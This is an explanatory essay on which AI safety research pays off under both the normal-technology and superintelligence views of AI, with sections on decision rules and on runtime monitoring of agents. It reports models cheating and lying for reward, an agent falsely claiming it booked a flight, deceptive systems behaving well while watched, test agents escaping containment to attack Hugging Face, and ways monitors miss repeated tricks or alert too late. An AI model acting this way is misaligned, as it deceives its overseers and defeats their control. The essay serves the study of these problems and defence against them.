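# AI safety research that pays off whether AI is a normal technology or becomes superintelligent

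## The two views of AI's future and the safety work each calls for

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of it now concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train these models further to answer questions, write programs and follow instructions. They also run them as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input.

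Researchers disagree about where AI is heading, and so about what safety research is for. Those who hold the normal-technology view think AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive over decades, and that people can keep it under control by largely familiar means. Those who hold the superintelligence view think AI may soon exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, after which ordinary controls could fail. A researcher or funder who cannot tell which view is right has reason to look for work that would be valuable either way. Finding such work takes some care because the two camps also expect different things to go wrong and would intervene at different points.

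### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI should follow the patterns of past technological revolutions unless specific evidence points the other way. The term covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

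Their argument about speed separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention yields new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which people and organisations adopt those products, and for a disruptive technology it can require new workflows, company structures and laws. Narayanan gives an example from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck with the same title as the essay. The language model is the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, and early adoption looks like individuals making simple apps for themselves.

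Electricity is the main precedent for slow adoption. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a visible rise in productivity, because putting electric power into an existing factory saved its owner little. The gains came once owners rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The essay's example is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

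Some of the essay's evidence is now dated. Its figures on use come from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 interview, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI already writes most of the code in software engineering, the field where adoption has been fastest. He still expects slow effects there. He argues that deciding what to build is about a third of an engineer's work, that checking, delivering and taking responsibility for the result is another third, and that both parts have, if anything, grown as the coding shrank. This argument doesn't depend on low use, but it would fail if agents learned to do the deciding and checking as well.

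Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the safety argument is largely separate from the economic one. The safety argument starts by distinguishing capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but catastrophe also requires power, and people decide how much power a system gets. Several safeguards do not require the system itself to have good aims. The principle of least privilege, taken from cybersecurity, lets a program reach only what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Monitoring lets a person step in when the system behaves unexpectedly, and designers can make an agent's actions reversible.

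Alignment means giving an AI system good aims, so that it acts as its developers and users intend. In the essay's definition, a system is misaligned when it works as designed or commanded but the design or command failed to capture what people meant. Reinforcement learning is a notorious source of misalignment. The system tries things, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score leaves something out, the training doesn't reward the system for respecting it. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same few targets for points and never finished the race.

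Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is useful but should not be the main defence. In their example of misuse, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so most of the protection has to come from email filters and browser warnings. On misalignment, they argue that any system that took orders too literally would fail in low-stakes jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

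That last step is the weakest in their case. This screening works if a system behaves the same way in small matters as in large ones, which a deceptive system does not do. They call deception an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect a model's internals and that better AI also improves detection. Both replies are predictions about how well research will go. The essay also leaves out military AI, where someone might deliberately give a system a great deal of power.

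### AI as a coming superintelligence

The opposing view has an older literature. Its best-known early statement is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Prospect's sceptical article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* lists the book among the warnings that long preceded the present alarm. Bostrom argued that an intelligent system's goals need not resemble human ones, and that systems with very different goals would all seek resources, influence and continued operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. The usual example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers power because power helps it make more of them, and eventually turns the materials that people need to live into paperclips.

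This argument is about what such a system would do, with little about how it would come to exist. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario, with dates, for how automated AI research could lead there. In the scenario, AI takes over the programming at the company that develops it, and then the research itself. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario, names the milestones: an Automated Coder fully automates coding, and a superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress speeds up between them because the research improves the systems that are doing it. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement.

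A key disagreement is whether using AI to improve AI would lead to runaway progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it because they think the tightest limits lie outside the AI system. Drug trials take time, and much of what a firm knows exists only in its employees' heads. A better-designed model removes neither obstacle. AI 2027 argues that automating AI research would be enough to bring very rapid gains.

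*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) is a more recent statement of the view, based on how models behave now. In this series of lectures, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method of training language models on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any such estimate, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past cases nor a precise model from which to derive it, but the observations about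 cheating do not depend on the estimate.

### Where each camp would intervene

A diagram in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts both positions on one causal chain, in which rising capability gives AI systems power and power leads to loss of control. The essay assumes that capability will keep rising, so people could break the chain either between capability and power or between power and loss of control.

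People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that the link from capability to power can be broken. They expect a system far more capable than its overseers to get around its permissions and monitors, or to behave well until it no longer has to. They therefore concentrate on the link from power to loss of control, and want systems that would not act against people even if they could. Alignment matters so much to them because it has to hold when everything else has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the earlier link. They want to keep capable systems from gaining power, and they regard alignment as one more layer of protection.

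If AI is a normal technology, the natural safety work is auditing, monitoring, limiting access, building fail-safes and hardening whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage. The superintelligence view calls for research into what goals training instils, how to detect a model that hides its goals, and how to supervise work that people cannot check themselves. The two views can also favour conflicting policies. Releasing models openly spreads defensive tools and keeps power from concentrating, which helps if AI is normal, but it could also make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall. Narayanan and Kapoor still list some measures as "no regret" because they would help in either future.

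Research techniques are harder than policies to assign to one view. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning limits the power the agent gets from its capabilities when it blocks an attempt to reach a forbidden server. The same monitor helps with alignment when developers use it to discover that their training has produced an agent that looks for ways to fool its graders. This kind of overlap is the main reason to think that some research could be useful on both views.

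### Two disagreements under one label

The labels "normal technology" and "superintelligence" combine two questions, how fast AI will spread through the economy and whether people can keep control of very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can coherently accept one of their answers and reject the other.

In principle, AI could spread fast through a country while people keep control of it, because uptake depends on firms, habits and law, while control depends on whether the safeguards are strong enough for the systems they restrain. For example, most offices could hand most of their routine work to agents within five years, and people could still control those agents if each one can open only the files its task needs, a second system watches what it does, a person can undo its actions, and no group of agents runs anything on which many lives depend. Software engineering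 already looks a little like this, since agents write most of the code and people are still responsible for what is released.

Some people do expect such a future. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk that he expects change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, but doubts it will lead to catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing.

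Rapid adoption would make AI somewhat harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor's screening argument depends on there being time for systems to fail in small jobs before they are given large ones. They concede that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were so fast that regulators acted too late, so they want people to keep measuring the adoption rate.

AI could also spread slowly and still escape control. The barriers that slow its spread do little to restrain a model inside the company that built it, where no hospital or customer has to approve its use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost like a takeover attempt, though the agents lacked the ambition to take over fully and did not treat people as obstacles. Kaplan finds it far less alarming. Either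 way, the trouble began in testing, which seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise at deployment. They could answer that an agent able to reach the internet is effectively deployed, and that the barrier that failed was an ordinary one that ordinary engineering could strengthen.

Critics of the normal-technology view also treat the questions separately. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct but rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found two disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it around 20%, a gap that neither thought very large. Agreeing on a date would not resolve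 their other disagreement, which was over how well future AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and whether the mostly decent conduct of present models is evidence about that.

### The joint statement of November 2025

The two groups describe where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini. Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

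Both sides define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, the people who did it move to another, and some other step then limits the overall pace. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade.

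The claim about strong AGI that both sides accept is partly true by definition, because a system that adapts better than top humans will also be better at moving into whatever jobs remain. Accepting it does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they doubt that anyone will produce such a system by scaling up language models in a laboratory. They think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, and that this loop would limit the pace of development.

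More matters for research in what they say about alignment. All of them hold that it is unsolved for current systems, and that on the present course AIs will go on being misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They name four directions as worth investment:

- chain-of-thought monitorability, or how far the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers lets a monitor predict or catch what it does;
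- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity;
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI whose work is hard for people to judge;
- the science of generalization, which asks how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

They also want controls that would work even if nobody solves alignment, which means treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They oppose letting current systems run critical infrastructure on their own, though the AI 2027 team can imagine handing over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of alignment or adequate control. The signatories also call for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers.

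None of the signatories would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an agent still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. They describe an agent that gets lost in the booking site, doesn't buy a ticket and then lies that it did. Such an agent would be both unreliable and dishonest, which would be a nuisance whichever view of AI's future is right.

The two camps could not agree on how long other controls will last. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as helpful and expect other mechanisms to help manage AI's effects. AI 2027 accepts this for weaker systems but expects the other mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, at which point alignment has to work. So the camps endorse the same research directions but may rank them differently. Both endorse interpretability, for example, but one may want it as a useful inspection tool and the other as one of the few ways to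 catch a system that is hiding its aims. Their joint endorsement shows that each direction has some value on both views, but not how much it has on each.

### What each camp has revised since

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts repeatedly, in both directions. In April 2025 its single most likely year was 2027, and its members' medians were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might take the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. By the time of the joint statement, the medians for strong AGI had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

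The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly more in August. The large revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

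The revision depends heavily on one estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.3 would be a much less dramatic finding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, shares the group's worries but gives the 2027 milestone less than a 50% chance. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the trend, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google.

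The AI Futures Project has also moved from prediction to advice. AI 2027 came with a note that it was not a recommendation. Its successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their position, but they now state one condition more prominently. In September 2025 they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. By July 2026 the condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He added that people should take the possibility seriously and that he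 was not very worried about it. He was still presenting the normal-technology case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

In November 2025, everyone who signed the joint statement thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". A year later, Patel reports, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, so the signatories no longer share that expectation. Their four research directions do not depend on any date, but if Kokotajlo's forecast is right, there may be only about a year left to pursue them.

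## How to test whether a research agenda is robust

The joint statement establishes only that its research directions have some value on both views. Most competent safety research would meet that standard. A robust agenda would do substantial good on both views. To apply this stronger standard, a researcher has to decide how much good counts as substantial, and how to compare an agenda that does fairly well in both futures with one that does very well in only one.

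### Measures that should help in either future

Narayanan and Kapoor have already done a version of this sorting for policy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
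- building the capacity for good defences and good policy, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring developers to be transparent and bringing technical expertise into government;
- setting up specific safeguards, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, by promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one.

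Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups of measures "no regret". Spreading AI widely would help only if AI is a normal technology, but they would still pursue it cautiously for now, as long as policymakers are ready to change course.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar case for building capacity early. They argue that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how a government should use its ability to regulate AI, but that both should want it to have that ability. Some resilience measures would also be useful even if the danger didn't come from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of screening orders for synthetic biology products, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

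Nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it would do harm if AI is a normal technology, because it would concentrate the market in a few companies. Many products would then share the flaws of the same model, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, disputes this classification in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They reply that real proposals mostly restrict what large companies may do, or take the form of treaties between countries. Such measures could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. A policy's details can therefore determine whether it helps on one view or on both, and the same is likely true of a research agenda.

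Narayanan and Kapoor's list is too coarse for choosing between agendas, because it has only one entry for research on AI risks. It also leaves out opportunity cost. Funding a project that helps in every future can still be a mistake if the money would have done far more good elsewhere.

### Whether to rely on probabilities

People usually compare options under uncertainty by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of an outcome worth 100, for example, adds 10 to the total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for policy on catastrophic AI risk. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

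One objection to forecasting the risk from AI is that forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model to work from. Scientists have both for large asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgements, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. A high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate among the forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

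Forecasters' track records would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true odds of every event but never reports a chance below 1%. Showing that this person did worse than someone who always reported the true odds would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. They also worry that anyone who counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss will let even a tiny probability of it outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God.

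In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities with the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The site's combined forecast put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021. On 9 February 2022, Al Jazeera published an article predicting that Russia would not invade. Two days later the forecast reached 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that people can forecast an unusual event a few months ahead, when there are fresh signs to watch and the answer comes soon. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe, which run for decades and have barely been tested.

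The AI Futures Project instead replies that poor numbers do not justify inaction. In early March 2020, some people discounted warnings of a coronavirus pandemic because the warnings rested on unproven assumptions. The AI 2027 team thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make the same mistake by treating deep uncertainty about a danger as a reason to act as if they were certain of safety. This is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare. They ask for policies compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful "even if the risk is negligible". But as a reader commented under their 2024 essay, policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

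The dispute matters less for research than for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's central objection is that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify to them. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a foundation choosing between two grants restricts nobody's freedom. The foundation also needs a different probability, the chance that superintelligence will arrive while the research could still matter. Estimating that is closer to forecasting a technical milestone than to forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think milestone forecasts are more achievable, though they complain that forecasters often define a milestone as a set of exam results to make it precise.

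A funder could still reasonably distrust any single probability estimate, since the AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later and then earlier again in less than two years. It therefore helps to know what a funder can do without one.

### Choosing by regret

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when no probabilities are available. One of them, minimax regret, compares each option with the best that a person could have done in the same future. If V(a, s) is the value of option a in future s, the regret of that option is

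R(a, s) = (the highest value that any option has in future s) − V(a, s).

The rule is to find each option's largest regret across all the futures, and then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Regret is also central to robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate many plausible futures, test each policy in all of them, and look for one that does reasonably well across a wide range.

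*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) illustrates the method with a study of climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. They simulated people deciding how to use energy and picked 1,611 plausible combinations of values for the simulation's uncertain quantities. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret in each scenario. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if the new technologies either improved with scale or became better understood as people adopted them. Robalino and Lempert could therefore identify the conditions under which each policy made sense without first settling how likely those conditions were.

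Lempert and colleagues look for small regret across many futures but, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, do not specify how small it must be. Presumably each decision-maker sets the threshold. Anyone who calls a research agenda robust must likewise decide how much value counts as substantial.

In the technical sense, a policy has zero regret in every future only if it is the best available option in each one. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies only have to help in every future, so they could still involve a good deal of regret in the technical sense.

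### An invented example

Suppose a funder can support three kinds of safety research. General work is useful in both futures, and each of the other two is useful almost entirely in one. The invented figures in this table show how much good one unit of effort does, measured on the same scale in both futures.

| Research | Value if AI is normal | Value if superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6 | 5 |
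| Normal-only | 9 | 1 |
| Superintelligence-only | 0 | 10 |

Let p be the probability of the superintelligence future, so that the probability of the normal one is 1 − p. The expected values are then:

- general: 6(1 − p) + 5p = 6 − p
- normal-only: 9(1 − p) + 1p = 9 − 8p
- superintelligence-only: 0(1 − p) + 10p = 10p

General work beats normal-only work when 6 − p > 9 − 8p, so p must be above 3/7, or about 43%. It beats superintelligence-only work when 6 − p > 10p, so p must be below 6/11, or about 55%. General work therefore has the highest expected value only when p is between about 43% and 55%. A funder who is fairly confident in either view would do better to specialise, even though general work never does badly.

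The calculation also supports the point in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on implicit ones. A funder who puts everything into work that pays off only if AI is a normal technology is acting as if the chance of superintelligence were below 43%.

Minimax regret measures each choice against the best result in each future, which is 9 if AI is normal and 10 if superintelligence comes. A funder can also divide the effort, so the next table includes two mixtures.

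| Choice | Regret if AI is normal | Regret if superintelligence comes | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All normal-only | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| All superintelligence-only | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half normal-only, half superintelligence-only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9/11 general, 2/11 superintelligence-only | about 4.1 | about 4.1 | about 4.1 |

If the funder has to pick one agenda, general work is the safest, with a worst regret of 5. But an even split between the two specialised agendas lowers the worst regret to 4.5, although neither is robust on its own. The split has a payoff of 4.5 if AI is normal and 5.5 if superintelligence comes, because each agenda does well where the other does badly.

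The best mixture is mostly general work with some superintelligence-only work. General work alone has a regret of 5 in the superintelligence future and 3 in the normal future. If the funder moves a fraction t of the effort to superintelligence-only work, the first regret falls to 5 − 5t and the second rises to 3 + 6t. The two are equal when t is 2/11, at 45/11, or about 4.1.

A research portfolio can be robust even if some of its agendas are not. A funder should judge the whole portfolio by how it does in each future, and a specialised agenda can be worth including if it does well in the future where the rest of the portfolio is weak. An individual researcher who can work on only one agenda has less room to diversify, but can still consider what the rest of the field is working on.

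### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes constant returns, meaning that the hundredth unit of effort on an agenda does as much good as the first. Under that assumption, a funder maximizing expected value should put everything into one agenda, unless two are tied for best. In practice, the first researchers in an area often take the most promising problems, so returns diminish. That favours spreading effort, even for a funder with a definite p. Returns can also rise at first, if a project achieves little until it has a large team, and then dividing the money could waste it. The example also leaves out work that others would do anyway and the value of learning which future is coming before committing all the money.

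The common scale is a bigger assumption. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does require comparing a gain in one future with a gain in the other. The two camps disagree about that too, so using minimax regret to avoid an argument about p could easily lead to one about the size of the payoffs. If every figure in the superintelligence column were ten times as large, because much more is at stake if people could lose control, general work would have the highest expected value only for p between about 7% and 11%. The mixture with the smallest worst regret would put about 84% of the effort into superintelligence-only work. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these inputs as well, since they think the consequences of different policies are as uncertain as the probabilities.

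Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether rules of this kind depend on probabilities after all. They discuss a rule from Martin Starr's work in the 1960s that helped to inspire robust decision making. It gives equal weight to every possible value of p and picks the option that is best over the largest share of them. In the invented example, the rule picks superintelligence-only work, which is best over about 45% of the range, against 43% for normal-only work and 12% for general work. But if the funder treats the two futures as equally likely, general work has the highest expected value, at 5.5 against 5 for each of the others. Both methods are meant to express complete ignorance, yet they recommend different agendas.

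Another odd feature of minimax regret is that its recommendation can depend on an option the funder was never going to choose. The mixture it recommends here contains no normal-only work, yet removing that option would reduce the recommended share of general work from 9/11 to 6/11. Without normal-only work, the best possible result in a normal future would be 6 instead of 9, and general work would have no regret there.

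Minimax regret can help show where a portfolio is vulnerable and which assumptions would change the decision, but these problems make it a poor way to set a budget to the nearest percentage point.

### Four questions for each agenda

Real research does not have exact payoffs like 6 and 5, but a researcher can roughly judge the same things by asking four questions.

1. **What does the agenda yield if AI is a normal technology?** The answer should name the failures it would prevent and the people who would use the results. A method that works in a laboratory does little good in this future if hospitals, banks and software companies have no reason to adopt it.

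2. **What does it yield if superintelligence comes?** The research might help people to control the superintelligence itself, or it might help earlier, by catching faults in the systems that companies use to build it. In either case the results have to arrive in time. Ten years of careful work would be worth much less on this view if superintelligence arrived in two.

3. **Does the method still work as AI becomes more capable?** A method can be valuable now because current systems are unable to evade it, and fail once they can, which is what the AI 2027 authors predicted in Asterisk for controls other than alignment. Planners at RAND look for the assumptions whose failure would make a whole plan fail, and a researcher can do the same by stating what a system must be unable to do for the method to work. It is better still if there is some way to notice when that stops being true.

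4. **Could it do harm on either view?** Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of letting a chatbot read a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. This is meant as a safety measure, but it also gives the system more access to sensitive data. Tools that automatically find security flaws carry a different risk, because attackers can use them too. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders eventually gained more from earlier tools of this kind, but they also recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. If an agenda could do harm in one future, its value there may be below zero, and a funder who counts only its benefits will overrate it.

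## Monitoring AI systems while they run

Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring, among other safeguards, and both camps endorsed research on chain-of-thought monitorability in their joint statement. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also include real-time monitoring of agents in the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. But monitoring can mean anything from ordinary security logs to software that reads a model's reasoning, and some of these methods will probably stop working sooner than others as AI improves.

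### From a record to an intervention

Every monitor works from a record, and the easiest thing to record is what an agent does, such as the commands it runs, the files it opens and the web requests it sends. The record can also include the model's chain of thought, which may reveal an intention before the model acts on it. A monitor can also use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A classifier, a program trained to sort cases into categories, can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany dangerous behaviour.

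OpenAI described a system that uses all of this evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company post from August. It works in stages:

1. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
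3. The system sends an alert, ideally within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The last step matters as much as detection because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

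Half an hour is too long if an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds. A monitor can instead check an action before it happens. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an optional mode of its coding agent, Codex, in which another model reviews any command that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The agent has to wait for each review, so checking first makes the most sense for the few actions that can't be undone.

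### Why most alerts are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average it will raise:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alerts
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

That makes about 1,010 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

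share of alerts that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, since 10 real alerts among 1,010 is still under 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000. Reviewing the original 1,010 alerts at ten minutes each would take a person about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. Staff would also come to expect each alert to be false, which is dangerous because about one in a hundred is real.

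Reviewing alerts in stages makes this manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful model reads every alert and passes on 90% of the real ones but only 2% of the false ones.

| | Real cases | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the careful model | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |

A person now has about 29 alerts to read, which takes less than five hours. The careful model can be expensive because it checks only one action in a thousand. If it costs 200 times as much per action as the fast monitor, it adds about 20% to the cost of running the fast monitor alone. Running the careful model on every action would cost 200 times as much as the fast monitor.

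However, the whole system now catches about 86% of the harmful actions instead of 95%, because a later stage cannot recover harmful actions that an earlier one missed. The gain also shrinks if the careful model makes the same mistakes as the fast one. Authorised security testing, for example, looks a lot like an attack to almost any reviewer. If the careful model passed on 30% of the false alarms, people would have about 309 alerts to read, and fewer than 3% would point to harmful actions.

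The calculation treats each action separately, but a serious incident usually involves many. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each harmful step has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten, if the chances are independent. They often won't be, since a monitor that misses a trick once will probably miss it again when the agent repeats it. An alert at the tenth step may also come too late to prevent the harm.

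### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch things that the model's actions do not show, but only if the reasoning is informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027. Today's models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave, but a change in how developers train or design models could take this opportunity away.

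There is some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative when it matters most. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that these steps can give a monitor useful evidence even when they do not faithfully explain how the model got its answer.

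In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests to measure this. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide them into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether its behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find signs of that influence in the reasoning.
- Process tests give the model a problem with a known route to the solution. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for evidence that it took such a route.
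- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to detect something that researchers can establish independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that it could not have completed honestly.

Researchers can compare how well a monitor works when it sees only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its study, concludes that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Longer reasoning was also generally easier to monitor.

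Researchers need to score monitors on catching real cases without giving a high score to one that flags everything. They can use the geometric mean of a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses this measure for outcome-property tests, and OpenAI's code computes its square, which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity.

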